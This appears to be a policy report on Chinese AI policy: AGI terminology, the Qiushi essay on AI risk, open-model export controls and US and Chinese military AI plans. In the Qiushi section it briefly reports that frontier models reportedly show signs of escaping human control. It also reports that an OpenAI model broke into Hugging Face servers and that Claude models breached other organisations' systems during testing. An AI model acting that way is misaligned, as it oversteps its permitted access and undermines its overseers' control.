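Adoption also depends on fairly advanced models. An agent that schedules a factory's production is of little use if it often makes mistakes, so China would struggle to reach 90 percent adoption with poor models. But its models need only be near the frontier, and official documents often set no higher goal. The five-year plan's general aim for science and technology is "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields". Officials would have little reason to accept co-leading if they expected a single winner.

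The Chinese government most likely wants AI to be widely used first, on Chinese hardware, and still hopes to lead the world in the technology later. It may also be leaving much of the frontier work to companies, as the American government does. Chan notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about trying to achieve AGI. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, writes in the DigiChina forum that the new five-year plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach on state-funded projects. A company could use that freedom to work on frontier AI even though no national target requires it.

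## General AI in Chinese official documents

China's national plans set targets for using AI but not for reaching general AI. But the Communist Party's leaders used the term in 2023, local governments then wrote plans around it, and the 15th Five-Year Plan mentions it briefly. In November 2026, the party's theory journal published a warning that AI might threaten human survival. Specialists disagree about whether Beijing is trying to build general AI, partly because the Chinese term has two meanings.

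### One term for two goals

Chinese researchers use 通用人工智能 to mean AGI. But 通用 also means "general-purpose", and Chinese translations of the European Union's AI Act use the same term for "general-purpose AI", a category that includes the models behind ChatGPT.

If Chinese officials use "general AI" to mean AGI, they are pursuing something that nobody had built when they began using the term and that one country could build first. They would then have a reason to concentrate chips in a few strong laboratories. If they mean general-purpose AI, they want more and better models of a kind that already exists, and spreading computing power among many companies would make more sense.

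The most authoritative use of 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, is one sentence in the official readout of the Politburo's 28 April 2023 meeting on the economy, held five months after ChatGPT came out. In it, the leaders asked officials to attach importance to developing the technology, foster innovation and guard against risks. The preceding sentence was about electric cars, charging points and the power grid. Leaders who expected the first AGI to decide the contest with the United States would probably have given it more than one line in a list of industries, so the general-purpose reading fits better. But the Politburo did not define the term, and lower levels of government could interpret it in either sense.

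In May 2023, Beijing's city government issued 21 measures to promote 通用人工智能 (general AI), and it seems to have used the term for both existing large language models and AGI. Most of the measures would help companies build and use large language models. For example, cloud companies would supply computing power to universities and small firms, and hospitals, banks and government offices would try out the models. But the city also wanted researchers to explore "new paths" to general AI, such as robots that learn by acting in the physical world and systems modelled on the brain. The term probably means AGI there, because researchers would not need new paths to a technology that already existed.

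Later that year, the inland province of Anhui announced that it wanted to be among the first to enter the "era of general AI" by 2025. A provincial government could hardly have planned to achieve AGI in two years, so Anhui must have meant the wide use of large models.

Local plans guide a city's or province's own departments and budget, and they are weak evidence of national aims. Local governments compete for companies and for favour in Beijing, and putting a new Politburo phrase in a plan's title is an easy way to show that they are paying attention.

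The 15th Five-Year Plan has the most formal authority of these texts, but it mentions general AI only in passing and sets no target for it.

### Superintelligence as a separate idea

Chinese writers often treat general AI as a tool and superintelligence as a danger that might follow it. In January 2026 a commentator for People's Daily, the party's newspaper, opened a conversation with the AI researcher Zeng Yi by noting the enthusiasm for general AI, then turned to why the whole world was paying attention to superintelligence. An interviewee in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* describes AGI as an "information processing tool" that approaches or reaches human intelligence. Superintelligence, by contrast, would surpass people in every respect and resemble a living thing, with thoughts people might not understand and so could not easily control.

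These are newspaper interviews, and China Daily adds that the views are not necessarily its own. But the interviews suggest how an official could consistently want general AI and fear superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) finds that Chinese AI companies make a similar distinction, increasingly believing in AGI but not in superintelligence. The distinction would matter less if AGI could quickly build superintelligence.

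When Trump began to call all AI "Super Intelligence" in September 2026, China's foreign ministry treated it as a matter of wording. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said China "respects the U.S. formulation" and that all parties could build on the latest developments to seek consensus. Given the distinction described above, the change could have alarmed Chinese officials in private, but the two presidents had just met, so the ministry had a reason to be polite.

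Mei Yang, writing in October for the Chinese outlet Greater Bay Area Review, recognized that superintelligence in the strict sense did not exist yet, but took the new name as a signal that the United States was turning AI from a commercial industry into a project of national competition. Mei thought American technology companies went along with it because they expected lighter regulation and more government support. Mei also compared Trump's new Super Intelligence Force to the cross-department leading groups that China often sets up for a national priority.

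Mei also argues that the new term works as a firewall. Today's industry, which the government wants to speed up, would still be called "artificial intelligence", and the more distant dangers would be assigned to "super intelligence" so that fear of them would not hold the industry back. This is hard to reconcile with the order, which also applies the new name to today's chatbots and data centres. According to the introduction to Mei's article, the advantage will go to whichever power first turns its lead in AI into national strategic capability. This describes a race to use AI well, which a country could win without building superintelligence.

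The magazine *Beijing Cultural Review* used the order to introduce an essay by Jiang Yuhao on the limits of AI. Its editors cite analysts who thought the order was meant to bring the differing rules of the American states under federal control. Jiang is concerned that AI has not yet raised productivity in most industries and that a few large companies decide what it is for. Jiang presents China's AI Plus policy as an alternative to that American model.

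### Safety rules for the whole life cycle

On 3 November 2026 the NDRC, the state planning agency, promised to speed up legislation on AI. According to the news site ifeng, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, told a news conference that the government would create safety standards and ethical rules covering the whole life cycle of AI. Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose dangers, incidents and vulnerabilities. Officials would regularly review the rules and revise outdated ones.

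Wang also promised to limit the burden on companies by giving them transition periods, compliance guidance, and regulatory sandboxes for particular industries. The Five-Year Plan had already called for sandboxes and "triggered" supervision. At the same news conference, NDRC officials promised to extend AI Plus to more industries, so they evidently did not see safety rules as a reason to slow adoption.

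Standards for the whole "life cycle" could cover general AI models that a company has not released, but the NDRC has not said whether they will. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public. If a laboratory used an unreleased model to design the next one, the danger could arise before those rules applied.

The NDRC had already said on 31 July that it would speed up work on an AI law, according to the technology site ITHome. In November, the business magazine Caixin noted that China still had no single national law on AI. A statement at a news conference does not bind companies until the legislature or a ministry puts it into a law or regulation.

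Wang described AI safety as a global problem that no company, industry or country could solve alone, and wanted governments to cooperate on reporting vulnerabilities, warning of risks and responding to incidents. According to Sina Finance, Wang added that a Chinese model had recently helped deal with an international security emergency. None of these reported remarks referred specifically to general AI.

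### The *Qiushi* warning

*Qiushi* published a much starker article thirteen days later, on 16 November. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) argues that AI keeps improving through its own iteration, so what regulators have to govern keeps changing. Qing Yuan adds that advanced agents already show signs of continuous "self-evolution", and that traditional tests cannot predict the limits of what they can do.

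Qing Yuan then describes dangers that cross borders. In 2026, criminals used AI to fake recordings of politicians and to attack water and electricity systems in several cities. Military command systems shorten the time for decisions, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. "Even more alarming", Qing Yuan continues, frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and there might even be major risks that "threaten human survival".

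Qing Yuan states the signs of escape as fact and the rest as possibility, but gives no example of a model escaping, though readers in China could have thought of several. The ifeng report on the NDRC's news conference mentions that OpenAI had disclosed a model that broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, during testing. It adds that Anthropic had found three cases, in more than 141,000 evaluations, in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. These were all American models, so a Chinese official could accept the warning and still see escape as mainly a problem in American laboratories.

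The phrase for "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, is ambiguous too. It can mean the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, or more loosely a burst of progress, and jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers took it the second way. The first meaning fits the rest of the essay better, because Qing Yuan has just described AI that improves itself and whose limits are hard to predict. A burst of new products also would not explain why AI's goals might diverge from people's.

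Qing Yuan's essay never uses 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence, or AGI). It calls AI a 通用 disruptive technology, where 通用 can only mean "general-purpose". A search of Chinese documents for "AGI" would therefore miss the passage in which a party journal comes closest to discussing what might follow AGI.

Having described a threat to human survival, Qing Yuan asks for fairly modest measures. Governments should:

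- develop tools for detecting risks, tracing vulnerabilities and identifying deepfakes, and share them as open source;
- build systems of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, with safety red lines that nobody may cross, so that AI always stays under human control;
- let each country choose its own form of regulation and leave industry room to experiment;
- give developing countries computing power, training and lightweight applications;
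- start cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there.

Qing Yuan's essay does not specify the red lines, call for a pause or slowdown, or propose inspecting laboratories or limiting training. Cooperation on flood warnings would not directly help control a model that was improving itself. Qing Yuan argues that rival powers are not ready to agree on more, and that distrust is already blocking work on military AI and joint risk assessment.

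The warning also had a diplomatic use. It came three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, and Qing Yuan blames "certain countries" for unilateral export controls and exclusive clubs. A danger that no country can manage alone is a good argument against both. But Chinese officials did not need the warning to object to export controls, since they had done so for years without mentioning human extinction.

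Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by jacquesthibs, calls the essay the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the byline gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan, and the essay contains no orders, though some readers may take it as the journal's own view. *Qiushi*'s website ran a shorter version on 27 November that left out the proposals but kept the warning word for word, so the editors evidently did not regret publishing it. Similar language in a Politburo readout or in the text of the AI law would be stronger evidence of a change in policy.

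### Prize or danger

The official texts describe general AI, or what might follow it, in quite different ways:

| Text | Authority | As something to gain | As a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo readout, April 2023 | Party's top leaders; sets priorities | Worth developing | Unspecified risks to prevent |
| Beijing's measures, May 2023 | City departments only | Local industry and research | Cautious regulation |
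| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Approved by the legislature | Brief mention, no target | Covered only by rules for AI in general |
| NDRC statement, November 2026 | Announces planned rules | Not singled out | Not singled out |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Authoritative opinion, no orders | Term absent; AI in general drives growth | Loss of control and a threat to human survival |

Chinese officials present general AI as both an opportunity and a danger, but none of these texts describes a prize, such as a lasting advantage, for the first country to build it. Qing Yuan ends by comparing AI to a legendary fast horse that people must learn to ride, and asks for its benefits to reach countries that have been left behind.

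### Whether Beijing seeks AGI

Chan, of Brookings, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers was "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. His evidence includes the 2017 plan and AI Plus, which are mostly about adoption, and a new $138 billion state venture capital fund whose main targets include robots and other physical AI. Chan does describe one Chinese effort, to make chips, as "Manhattan Project-like".

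Others reach similar conclusions. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), Sheehan says that Xi sees AI as something that helps a huge number of industries, whereas Americans interpret every development by whether it brings AGI closer. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the Chinese government knew nothing significant about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. A state directing a race to AGI would presumably have known what one of its best laboratories was doing.

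Graylin also points out that Beijing requires companies to get approval before they buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which slows China's own laboratories. This may be the best evidence for Chan's view, because a government that thought the first AGI would decide everything would be unlikely to turn away chips and accept that delay to help Huawei.

Public money does support AGI research in China. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with the city government's support, has AGI as its stated purpose. Its director, Zhu Songchun, also sits on a national political advisory body, and in 2023 he proposed that China give general AI the same importance as its early programme to build nuclear weapons and launch a satellite. But the Five-Year Plan contains no trace of this proposal, such as a deadline or a dedicated programme, which suggests that the leadership did not accept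 it.

Company founders are more openly ambitious. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appeared devoted to building AGI. Moonshot also names AGI as a goal. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie considers self-improving AI a critical path to AGI and a new risk to human oversight. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.

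Founders have a reason to sound ambitious in front of investors, though DeepSeek and Moonshot have also built models close to the frontier. A bigger problem is that these are the aims of companies rather than the government, and Chan accepts that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. The companies' budgets are also limited by American standards. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

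Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who calls himself an outlier, tells Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He also says the firms see themselves as fast followers that can let American labs solve the hard safety and security problems and then build on the solutions. That plan makes sense only if coming second is still worthwhile, so even companies that want AGI may not believe in a single winner.

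Spending on robots is weaker evidence for Chan's account than it looks. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, also quoted by Thompson, writes that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to come from interaction with the physical world rather than from a sudden explosion in software. If they are right, a robot that learns to sort parts in a factory serves AI Plus and is also a step towards AGI. Spending on robots would then fit both accounts, so it cannot show that Beijing has rejected AGI. Most spending on chips also fits both accounts.

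Chan's view would be harder to defend if the central government gave one laboratory priority access to the country's best chips, merged the leading companies' research teams, set a date for reaching general AI, or let in as many foreign chips as possible at Huawei's expense. The opposing view would be weaker if Chinese companies obtained far more chips and officials steered them towards serving factories and hospitals, leaving little for training larger models. Observers relying on these signs could miss a secret programme for a while, but a training cluster large enough to compete at the frontier would be hard to hide because it would need so many chips and so much electricity.

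For now the evidence favours Chan's account of what the state is doing, but the founders' statements show that this account does not fit China's whole AI industry. The government already supports the laboratories that want AGI, and if one of them came close to building it, officials could quickly adopt that goal without having planned to.

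## Chinese policy on open models and AI exports

China's government promoted open source in AI years before DeepSeek made Chinese open models famous. The State Council made open source a principle of its 2017 AI plan, and in 2025 it encouraged universities to give students course credit for open-source work. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on its most advanced AI, with a simple process for companies that publish their models.

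### Sharing at home

The last of the 2017 plan's four basic principles is to be "open-source and open". Under this principle, the State Council wanted companies, universities and research institutes to create AI together and share it, civilian and military researchers to share their results, and China to take part in AI research abroad. At the time, open source in AI mostly meant software for building models, such as Google's TensorFlow. Nobody had a large language model to publish, so the principle doesn't settle whether a company should give away its best model. But it came before the American controls on AI chips and before DeepSeek, so neither can be the original reason for official support for open source.

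In Item 11 of the 2025 AI Plus Opinions, the State Council supports communities in which developers share models, tools and datasets, and it wants a system for evaluating and rewarding contributions. Universities would count open-source work towards students' course credits and consider it when judging the achievements of their staff. This could change what researchers spend time on, because a doctoral student who repairs widely used training software usually gets little for it, while a published paper can lead to a job. It could also produce many trivial contributions if universities count them without judging their quality.

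Item 11 appears in the chapter on basic support for AI, alongside chips, data and skilled staff. This suggests the State Council sees open source as one of the things an economy needs to use AI widely, which is the adoption prize. The item ends with a different aim, to develop "internationally influential open-source projects and development tools". This is closer to the market prize, though the State Council sets no numerical target for it.

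Tools may matter as much as models, because a developer who learns a Chinese software framework may find it easier to switch to Chinese chips later. The Opinions separately call for software to support those chips. A community based in China would also depend less on foreign websites such as Hugging Face, the American-owned site where DeepSeek published V4 Pro. Item 11 mentions neither advantage, and it does not require any company to publish a model.

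### An international public good

In the section on global cooperation, the State Council asks officials to "treat AI as an international public good that benefits humanity". It wants AI technologies to be open-source and accessible. It also wants China to cooperate on computing power, data and talent, and to help developing countries build their own abilities.

Chinese officials probably use "international public good" loosely, to mean a benefit that China offers to other countries. It is a stock phrase in Chinese diplomacy, and officials have long applied it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Economists define the term more strictly. They call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded. Published weights fit this definition fairly well, but closed models don't, because their owners can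 cut off customers, and chips don't fit at all.

China had made a similar offer a month earlier in its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's AI Action Plan. Its 13 points address all countries and set no targets for China. They call for cross-border open-source communities, so that countries don't each pay for the same work, and for safety guidelines for those communities. But the plan asks for a free flow only of "non-sensitive" technical resources, and doesn't define which ones are sensitive.

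At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, and the headquarters will be in Shanghai. Agreements of this kind usually take effect only after enough governments ratify them.

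Membership may already have a practical benefit. In October, the commerce ministry's spokesperson promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that members need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. The United States similarly offers its AI stack to countries willing to join an American alliance. If members can get the technology more easily than non-members can, it is not quite a public good, though the promise might only mean faster paperwork.

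### The October 2026 draft

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 more technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November.

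*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports 14 prohibited technologies and 26 restricted ones across the three fields. The table combines AI entries from that article, the ministry's statement and a detailed account in the Chinese magazine Nanfeng Chuang. "Core data" is the most sensitive category in Chinese data law and covers matters such as national security, and "important data" is the level below.

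| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| AI that generates and alters malicious code | Prohibited |
| Models trained on China's core data | Prohibited |
| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Models trained on important data | Restricted |
| Core technology of large models that used at least 10^26 training operations, have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten | Restricted |
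| Agents that can plan at least 20 steps, work in groups of at least 60 or use at least 200 outside tools, each with minimum success rates | Restricted |
| Design of AI chips with components packed closely side by side or stacked | Restricted |

A large model needs to meet only one of the three tests. The first uses the same number of operations as the American control of January 2025, but the test of size could catch models that used far less computing. Many new models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters work on each piece of text. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion at a time and learns from 40 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, its training takes

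$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times (4 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, about an eighth of the threshold. China would still restrict it for its size. The top-ten test is harder to apply, because different rankings put different models in the top ten.

For restricted technology, the rules then depend on how a foreign user gets access:

| Form of access | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|
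| Weights that are already public | None |
| An app, website or programming interface, or a light version on the user's device | None |
| A new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Installation in a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Private installation on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Sale or licensing of the technology to a foreign company | Ordinary licence, with some exceptions |

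The spokesperson says the automatic licence in effect lets companies export as soon as they report. The ministry also offers it for joint research that uses foreign resources, for having chips made abroad and for helping to write international standards. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that these distinctions could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding overseas.

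From the day of the announcement until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including exports already under way. They must report the recipient, country, intended use and expected value, and decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

It is unclear how the registration duty applies to a new open-weight model. The exports that companies must register include licensing a technology for use abroad, and an open-source licence arguably does this for everyone at once. But a public release has no single recipient or destination to enter on the form.

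### What Beijing wants to withhold

The prohibited entries concern cyberattacks and the state's own data and systems. The ministry's spokesperson said that AI-written malicious code could harm critical infrastructure and military or government systems, and that non-state groups or malicious organisations might obtain the technology. AsiaOne reports that models such as Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions. Chinese officials therefore have reason to control this ability both because others could misuse it and because China could use it.

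The lenient treatment of open models weakens that control. A general model can find vulnerabilities even if it wasn't built to, as Z.ai's open GLM 5.3 did when it turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks. Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's answers specify how much cyber ability would make an ordinary open model a prohibited technology. If officials judge a model only by its intended purpose, a company could publish much of the capability they want to keep from attackers.

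The treatment of frontier models looks even odder, because a company could publish a model's weights worldwide more easily than it could install them privately for one foreign customer. The same was true under the American rule of 2025.

The rule makes more sense if Beijing mainly wants to keep the ability to build the next model. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run and adapt it, but does not get the developer's training data or team. A foreign company that buys the developer may get both.

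China had just dealt with such a purchase. Manus, a Chinese startup with a popular AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the state planning agency ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Nanfeng Chuang describes the case as an important reason for the new controls.

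The entries on computing clusters and chip design also fit this explanation, because both concern the means of making and running AI. The spokesperson added that the ministries would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced, and the threshold for the top-ten test rises as other countries' models improve. So Beijing, like BIS in 2025, appears to value some technology for being ahead of what others have. But it is still willing to let a company give away a leading model, which would be strange if it thought the country with the most capable model would win everything.

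### How open Chinese models are

The draft could have been much stricter. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, officials began private talks in June 2026 about restricting foreign access to China's best models, both open and closed. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) says the commerce ministry led the talks and names Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai as participants. Reuters reported that the talks also covered unreleased models.

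Officials thus considered closing off the best open models, then proposed to leave publication almost unrestricted. Their choice is better evidence of support for openness than a general principle, because they had a specific alternative. According to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), models that are already open fall outside the controls, while future releases get automatic licences. The ministry could later stop issuing those licences automatically, and companies would then need its approval to publish.

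There was no sign of this in November. Within two weeks of the comment period's end, the People's Daily Online article *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) celebrated Moonshot's publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called the world's largest open model. The model's predecessor, K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters, so K3.1 Pro is well inside the restricted range.

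Some Chinese companies have kept models closed even though they were free to publish them, probably because they could earn more by selling access. Baidu has kept ERNIE 5.0 closed, and Nanfeng Chuang points out that the model is above the size limit and can't use the exemption for public technology. In 2025 Alibaba published many Qwen models but not the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest at the time, and ByteDance kept the main models behind its Doubao chatbot closed. These choices make it hard to treat every Chinese open release as the result of a state plan.

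Chinese companies' open releases are also mostly limited to model weights, as People's Daily Online acknowledges. The State Council wanted companies to share datasets too, but the draft controls would add restrictions on models trained on sensitive Chinese data.

### Why Beijing supports openness

The best-documented reason for China's support of open models is faster adoption at home. The State Council wants "inclusive and efficient" ways of using open source, and AI Plus sets targets for the spread of AI devices and agents. A manufacturer that can download a good model doesn't have to pay to train one. For example, the display maker BOE built a model on Chinese open models and combined it with data from its production lines. It uses AI to detect tiny defects and plan repairs.

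The usage figures in People's Daily Online also suggest that a government interested only in foreign users would be overlooking a much larger group at home. China processes more than 500 trillion tokens a day, or over 3,500 trillion a week. In the week of 9 to 15 November, Chinese models on the OpenRouter service processed 119 trillion, about 3 percent as many. The comparison is rough, because OpenRouter is only one route to foreign users and the domestic total includes closed models.

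Official texts also often mention developing countries, and they describe the aim as helping them. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) presents the models as affordable tools that could narrow a global "intelligence gap". The idea that China wants political influence in return is mostly an inference by outsiders, though a reasonable one, since the State Council wants internationally influential projects. Singapore is wealthy, but it offers an example of how such influence might begin. Its national AI programme used Alibaba's Qwen to build a model for Southeast Asian languages. The programme's engineers now have a reason to follow Alibaba's next release, although Beijing can't take back the weights they already have.

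Officials can count users of Chinese open models more easily than they can measure the models' influence. A chief engineer at the industry ministry said in July 2026 that people had downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times, according to 人民網日本語版's *中国、AIオープンソースLLMの世界累計ダウンロード数が100億回を突破* (2026). Downloads alone bring in no money, but People's Daily Online says companies can sell cloud access, agents and help with adapting models.

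Outside analysts also see open models as a way around China's shortage of chips. If a company in Jakarta runs Moonshot's Kimi model on its own servers, Moonshot gains a user without using any of its own chips. Sharing also means that fewer Chinese companies have to train similar models from scratch. The official documents recommend sharing to save resources, but don't cite American chip controls as the reason. The argument is plausible for a laboratory that wants foreign users quickly, but weaker for one that needs revenue, because the company in Jakarta may never pay Moonshot anything.

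The idea that Beijing wants to deny American companies their profits has the least direct support. None of these official texts lists it as an aim. Free Chinese models do lower the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, and Chinese officials have almost certainly noticed. But in the summer of 2026, officials considered restricting the best open models, which take the most customers from American laboratories. They would have had little reason to do so if the main purpose of releasing those models had been to hurt American companies.

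The government may instead be backing an approach that companies had already made successful. DeepSeek published R1 seven months before item 11 appeared, and the government apparently knew little about the company's work beforehand. Laboratories have their own reasons to publish their models, such as attracting engineers and winning the trust of foreign customers who would not send data to a server in China. In that case, official support could weaken if the leading companies decided that closed models were more profitable, since Chinese policy does not oblige them to keep publishing.

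## Military AI plans in both countries

The main economic plans of both governments contain little about warfare. The Pentagon's AI strategy, published in January 2026, treats fielding AI quickly as the way to win. China has published nothing as specific. Its aims appear in a 2019 defence white paper, passages of its national plans, and thousands of procurement notices from its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

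### From "AI-ready" to "AI-first"

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 and received its final report in March 2021. The commissioners, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, according to ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*. The Washington Times (2021) quotes their conclusion that "we must win the AI competition".

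The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* (2021) did not expect the AI race to end in a single victory. It said the race was "not like the space race to the moon", though the White House compared the two four years later in its AI Action Plan. The report's chapter *AI and Warfare* argued that even with the right technology, American forces would be at a disadvantage if they failed to change how they fought. The report called for an "AI-ready" military by 2025, whose members had basic digital skills and the software they needed, a target the armed forces could reach whatever China did.

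In its strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, set the goal of "Military AI Dominance". Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that American forces already led their adversaries in integrating AI and had to build on that lead. He told them to become "AI-first", which means redesigning their work as if today's AI had existed when they first planned it. He expected the race to last "for the foreseeable future" and did not specify how large a lead would count as dominance.

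Most of the strategy's early work falls under seven projects:

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations of war against an enemy that has AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
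| Project Grant | Deterrence that applies changing pressure and produces results officials can interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Leading American models for three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

Each project has one leader, who must report progress monthly and had six months to give future users a first demonstration. The military services and regional commands each had 30 days to choose at least three more projects to follow the same approach.

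### Speed as the measure of success

Hegseth calls the rate of adoption and the time each cycle of work takes "decisive variables". The Pentagon's AI office must track how fast each project deploys its systems, how much people use them and how the systems affect missions. Further funding for AI projects will then depend largely on usage and mission results. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the office had 30 days to define its measures of deployment speed.

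The Pentagon also considers the quality of the models, but judges it by how new they are. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and makes this a main criterion for buying them. He sets no minimum score for planning or intelligence work, but he does ask for benchmarks of "objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning.

Hegseth also favors speed over safety, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably an AI system does what people intend. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

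The clearest public result so far is the spread of GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025. By July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users, more than half of the Pentagon's three million staff, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). But officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told reporters that they did not want the platform's models used for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). An OpenAI official suggested using them to draft transport requirements and reconcile supply records. Saving a supply officer an hour a day would help in a war, but the number of users is little evidence of whether American forces would beat Chinese ones.

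Even office software can reach the Pentagon late. In June, OpenAI said ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It joined on 31 August, almost two months late, after months of security testing (Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Adding a new supplier takes more work than updating an existing model, so this was not a direct test of the 30-day rule, but it does suggest how much security work the Pentagon will have to speed up to meet that rule.

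### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese officials describe military modernisation in three stages. Mechanization brought in modern vehicles and weapons, and informatization connected them through networks and data. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that the third stage, "intelligentization" (智能化), is the use of AI and other new technologies. The PLA wants to paralyse an opponent by striking the sensors, communications and command posts that let its forces work together. AI would help the PLA find those weak points and strike them sooner. The PLA also hopes that AI advice will make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers.

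The State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019) says intelligent warfare is "on the horizon". The white paper acknowledges that the PLA had not finished mechanizing, faced a growing technological gap, and "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". China set three goals, none of which depends on having the best AI model: to mostly complete mechanization by 2020, to basically complete the modernization of its forces by 2035, and to have "world-class forces" by the middle of the century.

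A country that is behind in current warfare has reason to welcome a new kind, in which its rival's older strengths may count for less. The white paper does not make this argument, but it fits Chinese leaders' expectations for "military-civil fusion", the policy of having the armed forces and the civilian economy share technology, people and facilities. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that these leaders believe the policy can help the PLA match and eventually surpass American forces. The State Council made fusion one of the main tasks in its 2017 AI plan, which called for AI to support command decisions, war simulations and military equipment.

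The defence chapters of China's *15th Five-Year Plan* continue this policy. By 2030 the government wants to speed up work on "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and on ways to counter an enemy's equivalents. It also wants to make better use of military data and improve how the PLA adopts advanced civilian technology. The chapters contain no figures for these goals.

In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang sees the promise of special "green channels" for civilian technology as a sign that earlier efforts disappointed. The PLA's own newspaper reported in 2019 that military-civil fusion was slow or stalling in some regions. Hegseth complains of similar obstacles in the Pentagon. Both governments think their companies already have much of the technology their forces need, and that the forces are too slow to adopt it.

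### What the procurement records add

Hegseth's strategy lists further projects in a classified annex, and the Pentagon publishes little about how it uses AI in operations. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) complains that the Pentagon has released no meaningful information about the limits in its AI contracts. In China, how far the armed forces have deployed AI is a state secret, according to a Reuters investigation in the Taipei Times (2025).

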